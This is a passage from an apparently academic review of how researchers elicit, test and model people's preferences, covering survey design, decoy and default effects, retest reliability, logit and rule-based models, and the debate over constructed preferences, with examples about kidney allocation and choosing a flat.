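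The cost question in the example makes sense because households would pay, but it would be the wrong question if the factory had to pay. Gregory and colleagues mention an air quality survey in which 35% of people refused to name a sum or said they would pay nothing, although their other answers showed they valued cleaner air. In such cases the analyst can ask people to rate the value of each improvement in points, then convert the points to money using something with a known price, such as a ton of fish lost by a fishery.

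### Evidence that particular steps help

The best evidence concerns the third step. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tested "pre-exposure", which means showing people the levels an attribute can take before they see any options. For example, students choosing a holiday read that some resorts have almost no nightlife and others have a great deal, while a comparison group read only that nightlife was one of the attributes. Carlson and Bond expected students to form an opinion of each level as they read about it, so that irrelevant features of the survey would influence them less later.

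They ran four studies. In the last one, students listed the features that mattered to them instead of reading a list.

| Irrelevant feature | Option counted | Without pre-exposure | With pre-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of money or of clouds on the page | Cheaper backpack | 47% or 11% | 7% or 29% |
| Instruction to keep one booking or cancel one | Resort with no extreme features | 64% or 44% | 64% or 60% |
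| Decoy present or absent | Hotel that beats the decoy | 79% or 55% | 75% or 82% |
| Decoy present or absent (students' own lists) | Hotel that beats the decoy | 76% or 56% | 61% or 58% |

In each study, the irrelevant feature had a significant effect without pre-exposure and no significant effect with it. With groups this small, that pattern could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't by itself show that pre-exposure made a difference. A direct test of the difference, using the published shares, gives a clear result only for the backpacks. However, the effect was smaller with pre-exposure in all four studies, and the combined results would be very surprising if pre-exposure did nothing.

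Pre-exposure also had a drawback in the third study. When there was no decoy, 55% of students who had not seen the levels chose the hotel that the decoy was meant to help, compared with 82% of those who had. Pre-exposure may have protected students from the decoy, but it also seems to have changed which hotel they liked. With 82% already choosing that hotel, a decoy could not have raised its share much. In the fourth study, making their own lists hardly changed students' choices between the two hotels (56% and 58%). Asking people to list the levels themselves therefore looks safer, provided they know the subject well enough. Carlson and Bond acknowledge that they can't say whether the preferences formed after pre-exposure were better, only that they depended less on context.

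A 1980 study by Peter Wright and Mary Ann Kriewall, which Carlson and Bond describe, comes closer to testing that. They used a survey to predict which colleges high school students would apply to a year later. Some students first received a list of college features and sample profiles, thought about what they wanted, and made a practice choice. The researchers predicted these students' applications better than those of students who went straight to the survey. Because the students got all this help together, we can't tell how much the practice choice contributed. Hoeffler and Ariely's noise experiment gives some reason to think practice is most useful when it involves hard trade-offs.

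There is much less evidence for the procedure as a whole. When Gregory and colleagues proposed it, they knew of nobody who had used it to value an environmental resource. Fischhoff (2005) notes that psychologists who took part in such valuation studies seldom got to present a full design of their own and illustrate it in practice.

### Letting people say they are undecided

The resident in the example had to choose a plan, and many surveys force a choice in the same way, even on people who have no preference to report. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for being undecided. A person may feel a conflict between strong considerations, as when a runaway trolley will kill either her mother or 1,000 strangers. Or she may be indifferent, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If she has to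 answer, she may pick at random in both cases, and the researcher can't tell whether she was conflicted or indifferent.

Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled such conflicts in ways that did not match the researcher's model, such as choosing at random or following their most important priority. The model's estimates became much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the model needed considerably fewer questions.

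When two options are nearly tied, a researcher can learn more from indecision than from a choice. If the lake resident can't decide between ten more pairs of birds and €25 a year, she values a pair at about €2.50 a year. If she had chosen the birds, the researcher would know only that she values a pair at more than that. In a conflict, however, indecision doesn't mean that the two options are equally good to the person. Someone who can't choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers will probably still be unable to choose if there are 1,100. To test whether someone faces a near-tie or a conflict, a survey can improve one option slightly and ask again, which should settle a near-tie but not a conflict.

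Simulated people report indecision honestly, but real people may say they are undecided to skip hard questions, which are often the most informative. It therefore helps to offer separate answers for different kinds of indecision, such as "it makes no difference to me", "I have strong reasons on both sides" and "I need to know more". People can then be asked which way they lean if somebody has to decide.

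### Asking for reasons

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee writing the rules. They said which attributes should count, then compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The interviewers built the first pair around two attributes the participant had called relevant, with each attribute favouring a different patient.

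Participants' reasons contained information that their choices alone would have hidden. Some gave weight to time on the waiting list because long waits seemed unfair, while others saw a long wait as a sign that the patient was in danger. The interviewers had said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some of the second group gave weight to waiting time only once it reached that range. Both groups might favour a patient who had waited nine years over one who had waited two, but they could disagree if the waits were three years and one year. Some participants also considered only whether a patient had children, not how many. One said that she could not weigh the suffering of one child who loses a parent against that of two, so a model with a fixed weight per child would misrepresent her preferences.

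While explaining themselves, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One had said that working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some of the six said more information might change their answer. Most participants thought giving weights to attributes described their approach well, but they could say only which attributes weighed more, not by how much. They would probably have found it hard to assign the points in the lake example without help.

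An interview like this can't show whether the changes were improvements, because nobody made the same judgements without giving reasons. The people who defended a face they had not chosen also show that a fluent explanation can be wrong, so it is safer to treat a stated reason as a prediction to test. If a participant says that waiting time matters only after five years, the researcher can show her pairs in which both waits are shorter than that and see whether she ignores the difference.

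### Priorities about a whole rule

Some reasons concern the overall pattern of decisions, which no single pair shows. Flanigan and Si call people's standards for how a rule should work "priorities", and call holding several that can conflict "internal pluralism". Some priorities are inseparable, meaning that what they imply for one case depends on what the rule does in others. One example is proportionality, the wish that no group should bear too much of the harm.

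Suppose a participant thinks parents should usually get a kidney first, but patients without children should get about three kidneys in ten. She sees ten pairs, each with one parent and one childless patient who are otherwise alike. If she judges each pair separately, she picks the parent every time, and the researcher concludes that childless patients should get nothing. If she tries to express her view by picking the childless patient in three pairs, the logit model treats those three answers as errors around a value difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of parents. A rule that always gives the kidney to the patient with the higher estimated value would still give all ten to parents.

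More pairs would not help, because each pair covers a single case and not the pattern across cases. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't detect the most strongly inseparable priorities, even if the researcher knows that people may hold them. They propose asking for priorities directly, in writing and through structured questions, and using the answers to interpret the comparisons. In the kidney case, the researcher could show the participant two complete sets of ten decisions, one with all the kidneys going to parents and one with a split of seven to three, and ask which set she would prefer the hospital to adopt. Their model doesn't show how well people can state such priorities, or whether the wording of these questions would influence answers as much as the wording of ordinary questions does.

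### Whose preference is it?

A facilitator who helps people form a preference may end up giving them his own. He approves the list of attributes, sets the ranges and decides which inconsistencies to raise. If he lists swimming, boating and walking as three attributes and birds as one, residents may give recreation more points in total than if it were a single attribute. The risk is greatest when he also wants agreement. Gregory and colleagues suggest that the analyst return to groups whose totals differ and see whether small changes in their trade-offs would bring the totals closer. Some people will accept such a change to please him.

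Gregory and colleagues reply that every method affects the values it elicits, and that theirs at least leaves a record of the attributes, points and calculations for others to examine. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers a conventional survey, where nobody knows what respondents took into account. But a record helps critics find the method's influence without removing it, and it won't include a facilitator's tone of voice unless somebody records the sessions.

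Varying the facilitators directly tests whether they influence residents' preferences. Suppose four facilitators each interview 25 randomly assigned residents, and 60% of all residents prefer the beach plan. Chance would typically move each facilitator's share about 10 points up or down, so shares between 50% and 70% would be unremarkable. If one facilitator's share was 35% and another's 85%, they probably influenced the residents. But facilitators with the same training may all influence residents in the same direction, so the researcher should also vary the interview's structure, for instance by giving half the residents a list with one recreation attribute and the other half a list with three. If most residents in both groups prefer the same plan, that result doesn't depend on how the list divides recreation.

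A third group should answer without any help, to show how much the procedure as a whole changes the result. If 60% of the residents who had help prefer the beach plan and only 40% of the others do, which figure matters more depends on the purpose of the survey, as Payne and colleagues recognised in their building code. The town should use the answers given without help if it wants to forecast a referendum in which most voters will spend five minutes on the question. It has more reason to rely on the answers given with help if it is designing a plan that residents will live with for decades, as long as different facilitators and lists lead to similar results.

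## Testing and modelling the answers

People's answers vary, and a researcher has to find out whether they can be explained by a single preference order plus random error. If they can, a person should contradict herself about as often when asked again after a month as after an hour. Her answers shouldn't depend on the response format, the wording or which option is on the left, and she should almost never choose an option that is plainly worse. A researcher can test these predictions by repeating some questions and changing one thing at a time.

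### What a repeated question can show

Suppose a person always has the same probability p of choosing A over B. She answers A and then B with probability p(1 − p), and B and then A with the same probability, so the chance that her two answers differ is:

2p(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, someone who prefers A chooses it nine times out of ten and gives a different answer in 18% of retests, although her preference never changes. Changed answers alone therefore do not rule out a fixed preference with random error in the choices.

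A few repeats also reveal little about how consistent one person is. If a survey repeats six pairs and she has an 18% chance of changing each answer, she will change none of them about 30% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will change at most one of the six about 11% of the time, so it can be hard to tell these two people apart.

Group results can look stable even when individuals change their answers. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice. The majority switched lotteries in only four pairs, although many individuals changed their choices. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* describes a discrete choice experiment that repeated one question, which offered two care packages or neither. The share choosing each option did not differ significantly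 the second time, but only 57.9% of individual choices matched. If the two packages were about equally popular, random answers with the same shares would have matched about 45% of the time.

The same can happen with ratings. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) analyses 3,712 American households in which the same person rated their willingness to take financial risk on a four-point scale in 2007 and again in 2009. The average barely moved, from 1.72 to 1.83, but the correlation between the two answers was only 0.47. Some of these people may have had good reason to change their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews. A single retest can't distinguish them from people whose answers were noisy.

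### Errors, moods and changes of mind

To separate them, the researcher should repeat questions both within a session and across sessions. Imagine three people who answer the same question twice in each of 30 sessions, and who all choose A in about 90% of their answers. The first always prefers A but makes random errors. The second makes no errors, but has a one-in-ten chance of preferring B on any day. The third also makes no errors, but switches from A to B for good after the 27th session. The table shows how often two answers from the same person would differ.

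| Source of the changes | Same session | Next session | 15 sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Passing moods | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| One lasting change of mind | 0% | 3% | 20% |

Random errors cause the same amount of disagreement between repeated answers however long the gap between them, while drift, a gradual or lasting change in preference, causes more disagreement as the gap grows.

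Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, treats any contradiction within a brief session as an error, as he did in earlier work with Bahra. If a person's error rate on a question is e, her two answers to it in one session differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option she prefers that day. In his experiment, 22 people answered each question about gambles twice in each of 30 sessions. For 21 of them, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed.

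If people recognise a question and repeat their earlier answer, researchers using this test will underestimate the errors within a session and mistake the extra disagreement between sessions for drift. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* compared ways of measuring how people trade money now against money later. People's scores changed little, whether they repeated a test immediately or after a month. But the matching tests gave the closest agreement when people repeated them immediately, possibly because a matching strategy is easy to remember and reuse. Researchers should therefore put plenty of other questions between the repeats.

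Someone can also pass every retest without having a preference order. Birnbaum used gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as these:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

Suppose gamble X pays more than gamble Y two times in three, Y pays more than gamble Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. A person who always takes the gamble that is more likely to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, however often the researcher asks. Seven of Birnbaum's 22 participants showed significant evidence of such circular preferences at least part of the time. To detect circular preferences, a survey needs to include some groups of three options and ask people to choose between every pair in each group.

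However, a person's most frequent choices can be circular even if her preferences on any one day are not. Suppose she ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z on a third of days, Y, Z, X on another third and Z, X, Y on the rest. Over the study, she chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. To test for circular preferences, the researcher has to look at the three answers she gave in the same session.

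### The kidney questions over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed the 19 people in their first study and the 52 in their second who answered at least half of the questions. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. They randomised the side each patient appeared on and the order of the attributes, partly so that people would not notice the repeats.

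According to the paper's summary, people changed 10–18% of their answers to controversial pairs. For the four pairs that really divided the participants, the rate was 10–14%. These figures are the share of answers that differed from the person's own usual answer, which is lower than the chance that two answers by the same person differ. In the pair where 63% of all answers favoured the first patient, 14% of answers differed from the person's usual one, so two answers by the same person would differ about a fifth of the time.

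The repeats also show that the 63% split came mostly from differences between people. If everyone had been 63% likely to choose the first patient, people would have given their own usual answer only about 65% of the time, but they gave it 86% of the time.

People changed their answers most when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's attribute weights and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' values. This gap had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of answers for the controversial pairs. Part of this correlation is built in, because the repeated pairs supplied a fifth of the answers used to estimate the weights in the second study. If someone often switches on a pair, the estimated values of its two patients will move closer together. Estimating the weights from only the other pairs would avoid this.

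Haste did not explain why people changed their answers. For one pair of patients, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differing attributes didn't explain much either. One pair differed on all five attributes, but people gave their usual answer 99% of the time, probably because one patient was better on four of the five.

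Boerstler and colleagues do not report whether changes became more common as the sessions got further apart, so we can't tell how much was noise and how much was drift. They measured model stability by comparing predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 88% for simulated people who followed one fixed rule. The researchers took this difference as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But the simulated people made no errors, and errors alone would lower agreement between the models of real people. A fairer comparison would use simulated people with fixed weights who made errors as often as the participants did.

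The researchers were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, on about 74% of pairs. This comparison is uneven too, because they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but fitted each model of the same person to only one session of 60 answers. Models based on fewer answers are less precise, so they would agree less often even if nobody's preferences changed.

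### Changing the format, wording and layout

A study should repeat some questions in another response format. Errors alone will cause some disagreement between formats, which the researcher has to allow for. Suppose a person prefers A, chooses it 90% of the time and gives it the higher price 80% of the time. Her choice and her price will then disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. In more than two-thirds of these disagreements, she will choose A but price B higher, because her prices are noisier than her choices. Reversals can therefore go mostly one way without a format effect. But if she usually chooses A and usually prices B higher, occasional random errors can't explain the difference.

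*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* shows a useful design for this check. It measured the same people's attitudes to uncertainty in three formats, and again nine days later. With such data, a researcher can compare how much answers differ between two formats with how much they differ between two uses of the same format.

New wordings need a similar comparison. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* tested whether people rank life values the same way when the descriptions change. Such values usually stay stable for years and the experiments took minutes, so a change in someone's ranking probably came from the method or the wording. Less settled preferences could change by themselves, so half of the participants should see the old wording again and the other half the new one. The difference between the two groups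 shows the effect of the wording.

Randomising the layout keeps it from favouring one option overall, but its effect can still look like noise. Suppose a participant sees a pair 20 times. She chooses Patient A nine times out of ten when A is on the left and five times out of ten when A is on the right. Her overall share for A is 70%, and a researcher who ignored the layout would blame the other 30% on random error. It is better to add the layout to the logit model:

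log odds of choosing A = V(A) − V(B) + g × side

Here side is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right, and g measures the pull of the left side. Her log odds are ln(9/1) = 2.2 with A on the left and ln(5/5) = 0 with A on the right, so the difference in value and g are both 1.1. If the side had no effect, she would choose A 75% of the time. The same method works for the order of the attributes and the position of a question in the survey, if the researcher recorded them.

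A few pairs should also include an option that is plainly worse. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs, the first patient was at least as good as the second on every attribute, and respondents chose the first 99.7% of the time. Careless slips therefore probably did not cause the changes in the controversial pairs. But easy pairs don't show how people make trade-offs. They also don't show how often people make errors on harder pairs, so Birnbaum estimates a separate error rate for each question.

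### More consistent, or a different taste?

In a fitted model, a change in how consistently people answer can look like a change in what they care about. Suppose Patient A has one more child than Patient B and would gain one more year of life, but is otherwise alike. With weights of 0.4 per child and 0.1 per year, A is ahead by 0.5, so the participant chooses A 62% of the time. A month later, she chooses A 73% of the time. The table shows two sets of weights that would explain the change.

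| | Weight per child | Weight per year of life | Chooses A | One child is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.4 | 0.1 | 62% | 4 years |
| Second month, fewer errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 4 years |
| Second month, children matter more | 0.9 | 0.1 | 73% | 9 years |

As in the first kidney example, doubling every weight leaves the trade-offs unchanged, so the ratios between weights can distinguish the two explanations. If one child is still worth four years of life to her, she has become more consistent, but if one child is now worth nine years, her taste has changed. Her answers on this pair alone can't show which happened, so she also has to answer others in which children favour one patient and years of life favour the other.

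Ratios of weights become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. With many attributes, it is safer to fit two models to all the answers. In the first, each month has its own weights, and in the second, the later month's weights equal the earlier month's multiplied by a single number. For eight attributes, the first model has 16 weights and the second has eight weights and the multiplier. If the first model does not fit clearly better, a change in consistency is enough to explain the data.

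A change in someone's relative weights can also sometimes be detected with little modelling. In a logit model with fixed relative weights, a change in consistency moves choice shares towards or away from 50%, but never across it. So if someone used to choose A 62% of the time and now chooses it 35% of the time, and chance doesn't explain the difference, her relative weights must have changed.

*Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* shows how large such changes in consistency may be. Patients answered the same kind of survey twice, three months apart. The scale factor, which multiplies all the weights, fell from 2.5 to 0.3 for African-American patients and rose from 0.4 to 2.5 for white patients. A researcher comparing unadjusted weights could easily conclude that every feature of the treatment had become less important to the first group and more important to the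 second. The study does not establish that these differences were more than chance, and scale factors can't describe everything that changed. But 88% of the patients who gave pain relief at least half of the total importance in the first survey ranked it first or second in the next.

### Which model to fit

The choice of model depends on how the researcher thinks people decide.

| Model | What it assumes | When it misleads |
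|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | People make the same trade-offs throughout, with random errors | Preferences drift, or people use thresholds and other rules |
| Weights that vary with context or time | Trade-offs depend on the layout, earlier questions or the date | There are too few answers, so noise looks like change |
| Rules, such as tallying | People simplify the attributes or ignore the amounts | The list of rules is long enough to fit any answers |

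Fixed weights are a sensible starting point, but even they require an assumption about errors. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences unless one assumes something about the noise. For example, suppose B is worth 1 more than A to someone, but her error adds 2 to A's value 60% of the time and subtracts 3 the rest of the time. The errors average zero, yet she chooses A 60% of the time. Response times could reveal the problem. If people decide faster when one option seems much better, she will choose B faster than she chooses A, because B is ahead by 4 when she chooses it and A is ahead by only 1.

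The logit model also assumes that choice probabilities depend only on differences in value. In Birnbaum's counterexample, someone who is undecided between trips to Paris and Rome may always choose Rome plus $1 over Rome, but choose Rome plus $1 over Paris only half the time. The logit model can't produce both results, because the extra dollar would have to be worth a great deal in the first comparison and nothing in the second. Shubatt and Yang's model of difficult comparisons can, because it is easy to see that Rome plus $1 is better than Rome.

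If retests suggest drift, the weights can change by a small random amount between sessions:

weight in the next session = weight in this session + random step

When the steps are zero, this model is the same as the one with fixed weights, so the researcher can test whether allowing drift improves the predictions. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) develops a model of this kind for choices between gambles, in which a person's way of deciding tends to persist from one session to the next and their answers also contain random errors. Its simulations show that researchers often can't tell from overall choice shares which process produced the data, so they need the pattern of answers within each session, including answers to repeated questions.

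Rule-based models don't assume that people weigh amounts. Someone who uses tallying, for example, counts how many attributes favour each patient and chooses the one with the higher count. She would be undecided between two patients who are each better on four attributes, however large the differences. An easy test is to take a patient who is already ahead on years of life gained and raise that gain from 15 years to 25. A model with weights predicts that more people will then choose that patient, but tallying predicts no change.

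Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, combine rules with weights. Their model first applies a rule to each attribute and then adds up the results. A rule might treat any number of dependents above zero as the same, or count waiting time only after six years. One attribute can also change how the model treats another. The model learns these rules from a person's own choices.

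Cousins and colleagues' model predicted real answers only slightly better than an ordinary logistic model. They tested both models on data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, using answers not used to fit them. Their model predicted 90% of the answers in both studies, while the logistic model predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second. With simulated people who followed rules such as thresholds, their model predicted 89% and the logistic model 85%. That advantage is unsurprising, since the researchers gave the simulated people the kind of rules their model can represent.

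Retests show why there was little room for improvement. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time on hard pairs and 99% of the time on easy ones, and half of the pairs are hard, even a perfect model of her preferences will predict only about 92% of her answers.

The model may still be easier to interpret. In the model fitted to one participant, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted for much more than the second. The ordinary model revealed neither pattern, but it was almost as accurate for this participant (76% compared with 78%), so the evidence that the participant really decided this way is weak. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust such models. Showing the participant new pairs in which only the number of dependents changes, from none to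 one or from one to two, would test the rule directly.

Rules can also seem to explain more than they do. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, measured how far a few of eight simple rules could account for people's choices between lotteries. A score of 1 would mean that a single rule could account for every choice. In the largest dataset, with 686 people, the average score was 0.545. But two of the rules, to take the option on the left and to take the one on the right, together fit any set of answers and alone produce a score of about 0.52. The rules still captured something, because 62% of these people had higher scores than a standard utility model fitted to their own choices could explain. In another dataset, the average score was only 0.006 above the minimum that the left and right rules guarantee. Before concluding that people follow rules, a researcher should fit the same rules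 to answers simulated from a model with weights and check how well they fit.

### When earlier answers choose the next question

To save time, some surveys use each answer to choose the next question, a method called active learning. They usually present pairs that the person is likely to find close, because those answers reveal most about the person's trade-offs. If earlier answers suggest that one conviction offsets two children, for example, the next question will compare a patient with another who has one more conviction and about two more children. But people also change their answers most often on close pairs.

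In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed once during a survey of up to 50 questions. Some went from using all the attributes to using only the most important one, some did the reverse, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five attributes, the better of two adaptive methods usually recovered and overtook a survey with random questions. With ten attributes and a large change, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. Their earlier questions had been selected to estimate weights that the person no longer used, and the old answers still affected the selection of later questions.

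The source of the noise also affected whether adaptive questions helped. When the simulated people had fixed weights and made more errors on close pairs, the better adaptive method still beat random questions. When their weights varied from one question to the next, it beat random questions only if the variation was small. Adaptive questions also had little or no advantage when people used if-then rules but the program assumed that they added up weighted attributes.

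These are simulations with abrupt changes, so they don't show how often adaptive surveys fail with real people, but they do suggest some precautions. After the usual warm-up questions, the researcher can choose perhaps one question in four at random and leave those answers out of the fitting. If the model predicts those answers less and less well as the survey goes on, the person's preferences have probably changed, and the program should give less weight to the early answers or start again. Repeating a few questions exactly will help show whether the person has just started to make more errors.

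## Deciding which answers to act on

Repeating questions can show that a person's answers conflict for some reason other than careless error, but it doesn't settle which answer to follow, and often somebody has to act on one. Suppose a company is moving an employee to another city, and its housing officer will rent a flat for her before she arrives. As in the earlier example, flat A has 60 square metres and a 40-minute commute, and B has 40 square metres and a 20-minute commute. C has 50 square metres and a 50-minute commute, so it is worse than A in both respects. The officer sent her an online form with five questions, one of which had flat A already ticked.

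| Flats offered | Already ticked | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | B |
| A and B | A | A |
| A, B and C | None | B |
| A and C | None | A |
| B and C | None | B |

She gave the same answers when he repeated the questions, so her first two answers probably didn't conflict by chance. He has to sign a lease by Friday.

### What "constructed" means

If the employee constructed her preference while filling in the form, the officer may wonder whether she has a preference for him to follow. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) point out in *Values and preferences* that researchers use "constructed" to mean either that a preference changes with the context or that a person calculates it while judging or choosing. They argue that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, because context influences nearly every part of judgement and choice. For example, people's goals affect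 what they prefer, and those goals vary a great deal with the situation. In the second sense, preferences are constructed to different degrees, because how much a person calculates depends on her goals, her experience and the limits of her memory and attention.

A preference can be called constructed because the person works it out when asked or because it changes with the context, and either can happen without the other. A man who compares phone plans by working out the yearly cost has to calculate his preference every time, but he gets the same result however the shop words its offers. A woman may know without thinking that she wants coffee in the morning and wine in the evening, so her preference changes with the context even though she doesn't have to work it out. A researcher therefore can't tell whether an answer is reliable just from whether the person had to work it out.

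The first sense is too broad to help the officer much. If the employee wants a short commute because her new job starts at seven, her preference depends on context, but he should follow it because the job will still start at seven when she moves in. He has more reason to worry if her answer changed with something that won't affect her life in the flat, such as a tick on a form.

### The pillow dispute

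The officer might hope that the employee has a lasting preference that will emerge once she has lived in one of the flats. Simonson argued that such preferences exist in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He had been content with how he slept, but then he tried a new pillow and was surprised by how much he liked it. He took this as a sign of an inherent preference that had been dormant until he found the right object. Simonson accepts that construction often matters, but thinks much of the evidence for it comes from people's difficulty in judging attributes and trade-offs in absolute terms. When they can't tell how good something is, they rely on whatever comparison is available. Experiments that depend on such difficult judgements will then find a lot of construction even if people also have lasting tastes.

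Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, replied that theories of construction had never ruled out stable preferences, and that researchers already knew something about the conditions that produce them. They found the idea of an inherent preference unclear. They also argued that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. This weakens the evidence from the pillow, because if a high price can make a pillow feel more comfortable, sleeping on it for a night doesn't reveal a taste free of context.

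Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, were closer to Simonson but preferred the term "dispositions". Someone who has never seen a motion-sensitive games controller can hardly have a preference for one, but she may have a strong liking for lifelike games. On this account, people have stable dispositions towards general qualities and use them to construct preferences for particular products. For example, a buyer knows that she wants a faster computer and works out in the shop what a better processor is worth to her.

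Kivetz and colleagues add that the experiments on construction rely on some existing preferences. A decoy, for instance, can only influence someone who already knows which direction is better on each attribute. This is true, but it doesn't help the officer much. The employee has presumably always preferred more space and less travel, but that doesn't determine how much travel she would accept for more space, which is what her answers conflict on.

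Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is hard to test whether an inherent preference or the context produced a particular choice. Something in the shop that Simonson didn't notice may have attracted him to the pillow. Even if a person's preference never changes, she may be constructing it each time in the same context. Kivetz and colleagues suggest measuring people's dispositions before they encounter a product, asking for valuations during and after use, and studying children too young to talk. They also suggest estimating how much the context counts for each person, which is the θ in the relative-advantage model.

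An experiment could combine several of these ideas. Researchers would first ask people what they find comfortable in chairs, mattresses and shoes. Everyone would then sleep on a firm pillow and a soft one for two weeks each. The researchers would tell a random half that the firm pillow was the expensive one, and tell the rest that the soft one was. If people's final choices matched their earlier answers and the stated price made no difference, Simonson would have good evidence for inherent preferences. If the choices followed the stated price, people would have constructed their preferences even while using the product. People might also form firm preferences that neither their earlier answers nor the price predicted, and keep them when the researchers swapped the prices. This result would best fit Simonson's idea of a dormant preference, but it would also mean that no survey could have found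 the preference in advance.

The officer can't run a trial like this before Friday. But he can ask the employee what she thought of the commute in her last job, which is probably more informative than offering her another hypothetical choice.

### When the other options change what a choice means

Some researchers don't regard context-dependence as a fault. Schwarz argues in *Attitude Construction* that people evaluate things in order to act, so any useful way of evaluating must be highly sensitive to the present situation. He suggests that what an observer deplores as "context dependency" is "context sensitivity" to the person who has to act.

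The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when a single apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two.

- From {nothing, first apple}, she chooses nothing.
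- From {nothing, first apple, second apple}, she chooses the first apple.

Adding the second apple reverses the guest's preference between taking the first apple and taking nothing, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It even violates regularity, because she never chose the first apple when it was alone and now sometimes does. But the guest isn't confused, because she thinks it rude to take the last apple, and when there are two she can take one politely.

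Adding an option can also give people information. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant avoids the steak, but orders it after learning that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, because a restaurant that offers frog's legs probably has a good cook.

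These examples explain some of the laboratory effects better than others. People who know little about cameras could reasonably treat three cameras as a sample of the market and infer that $240 is an ordinary price. Huber and colleagues' students may have thought that a decoy beer showed which kind of beer was popular. But the people who chose between bets with stated odds already knew everything relevant about them. They could learn nothing about a 28% chance of $33 from seeing a 28% chance of $30, yet adding the $30 bet made the $33 bet more popular. Politeness and information also don't explain why students chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot.

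A researcher can test whether people are drawing information from the set of options by giving everyone that information directly. If adding a third camera leads more people to choose the middle one because it reveals the range of prices, telling all participants the range beforehand should remove the effect.

The same reasoning may resolve the conflict over the flats. The employee may have read the tick as advice from someone who knows the city, and the officer can find out whether it was. If a colleague ticked A because B is next to a railway line, her answer with the tick is better informed, and he should rent A. If the form automatically ticks the first flat on the list, the tick was not advice, and he should set that answer aside. She may also have left the tick in place to save effort, so he should ask her how she understood it.

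### Following only choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose that a planner should follow choices where they are consistent and accept the ambiguity where they conflict. This rule doesn't require anyone to know the reasons for a choice. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices can guide a planner simply because they are choices, whereas economists have usually said that choices deserve respect because they reveal what people really want.

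They describe each decision by the set of options and by an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the planner doesn't count as part of the outcome. Defaults, the way a form presents the options and arbitrary starting numbers are typical examples. Their rule, which they write as P*, is roughly this:

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

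The employee never chose C when she could have had A or B, so A P* C and B P* C, and the officer can rule out C. But when both A and B were available, she chose A in one question and B in another, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The rule doesn't depend on how often she chose each flat, so the result would be the same if she had chosen B in a hundred questions and A in just one.

This makes the rule hard to apply to noisy answers. If someone prefers B but slips 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance she will choose A at least once in a hundred questions. The theory starts from the options a person is willing to choose in each situation, so a researcher with real data first has to decide how many exceptions to treat as slips.

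One strength of the rule is that its rankings can't form a circle, even when a person's choices do. Suppose that X P* Y, Y P* Z and Z P* X. If the person were offered all three options, X would rule out Y, Y would rule out Z, and Z would rule out X, so she could not choose any of them. Since she must choose something, at least one of the rankings must be false.

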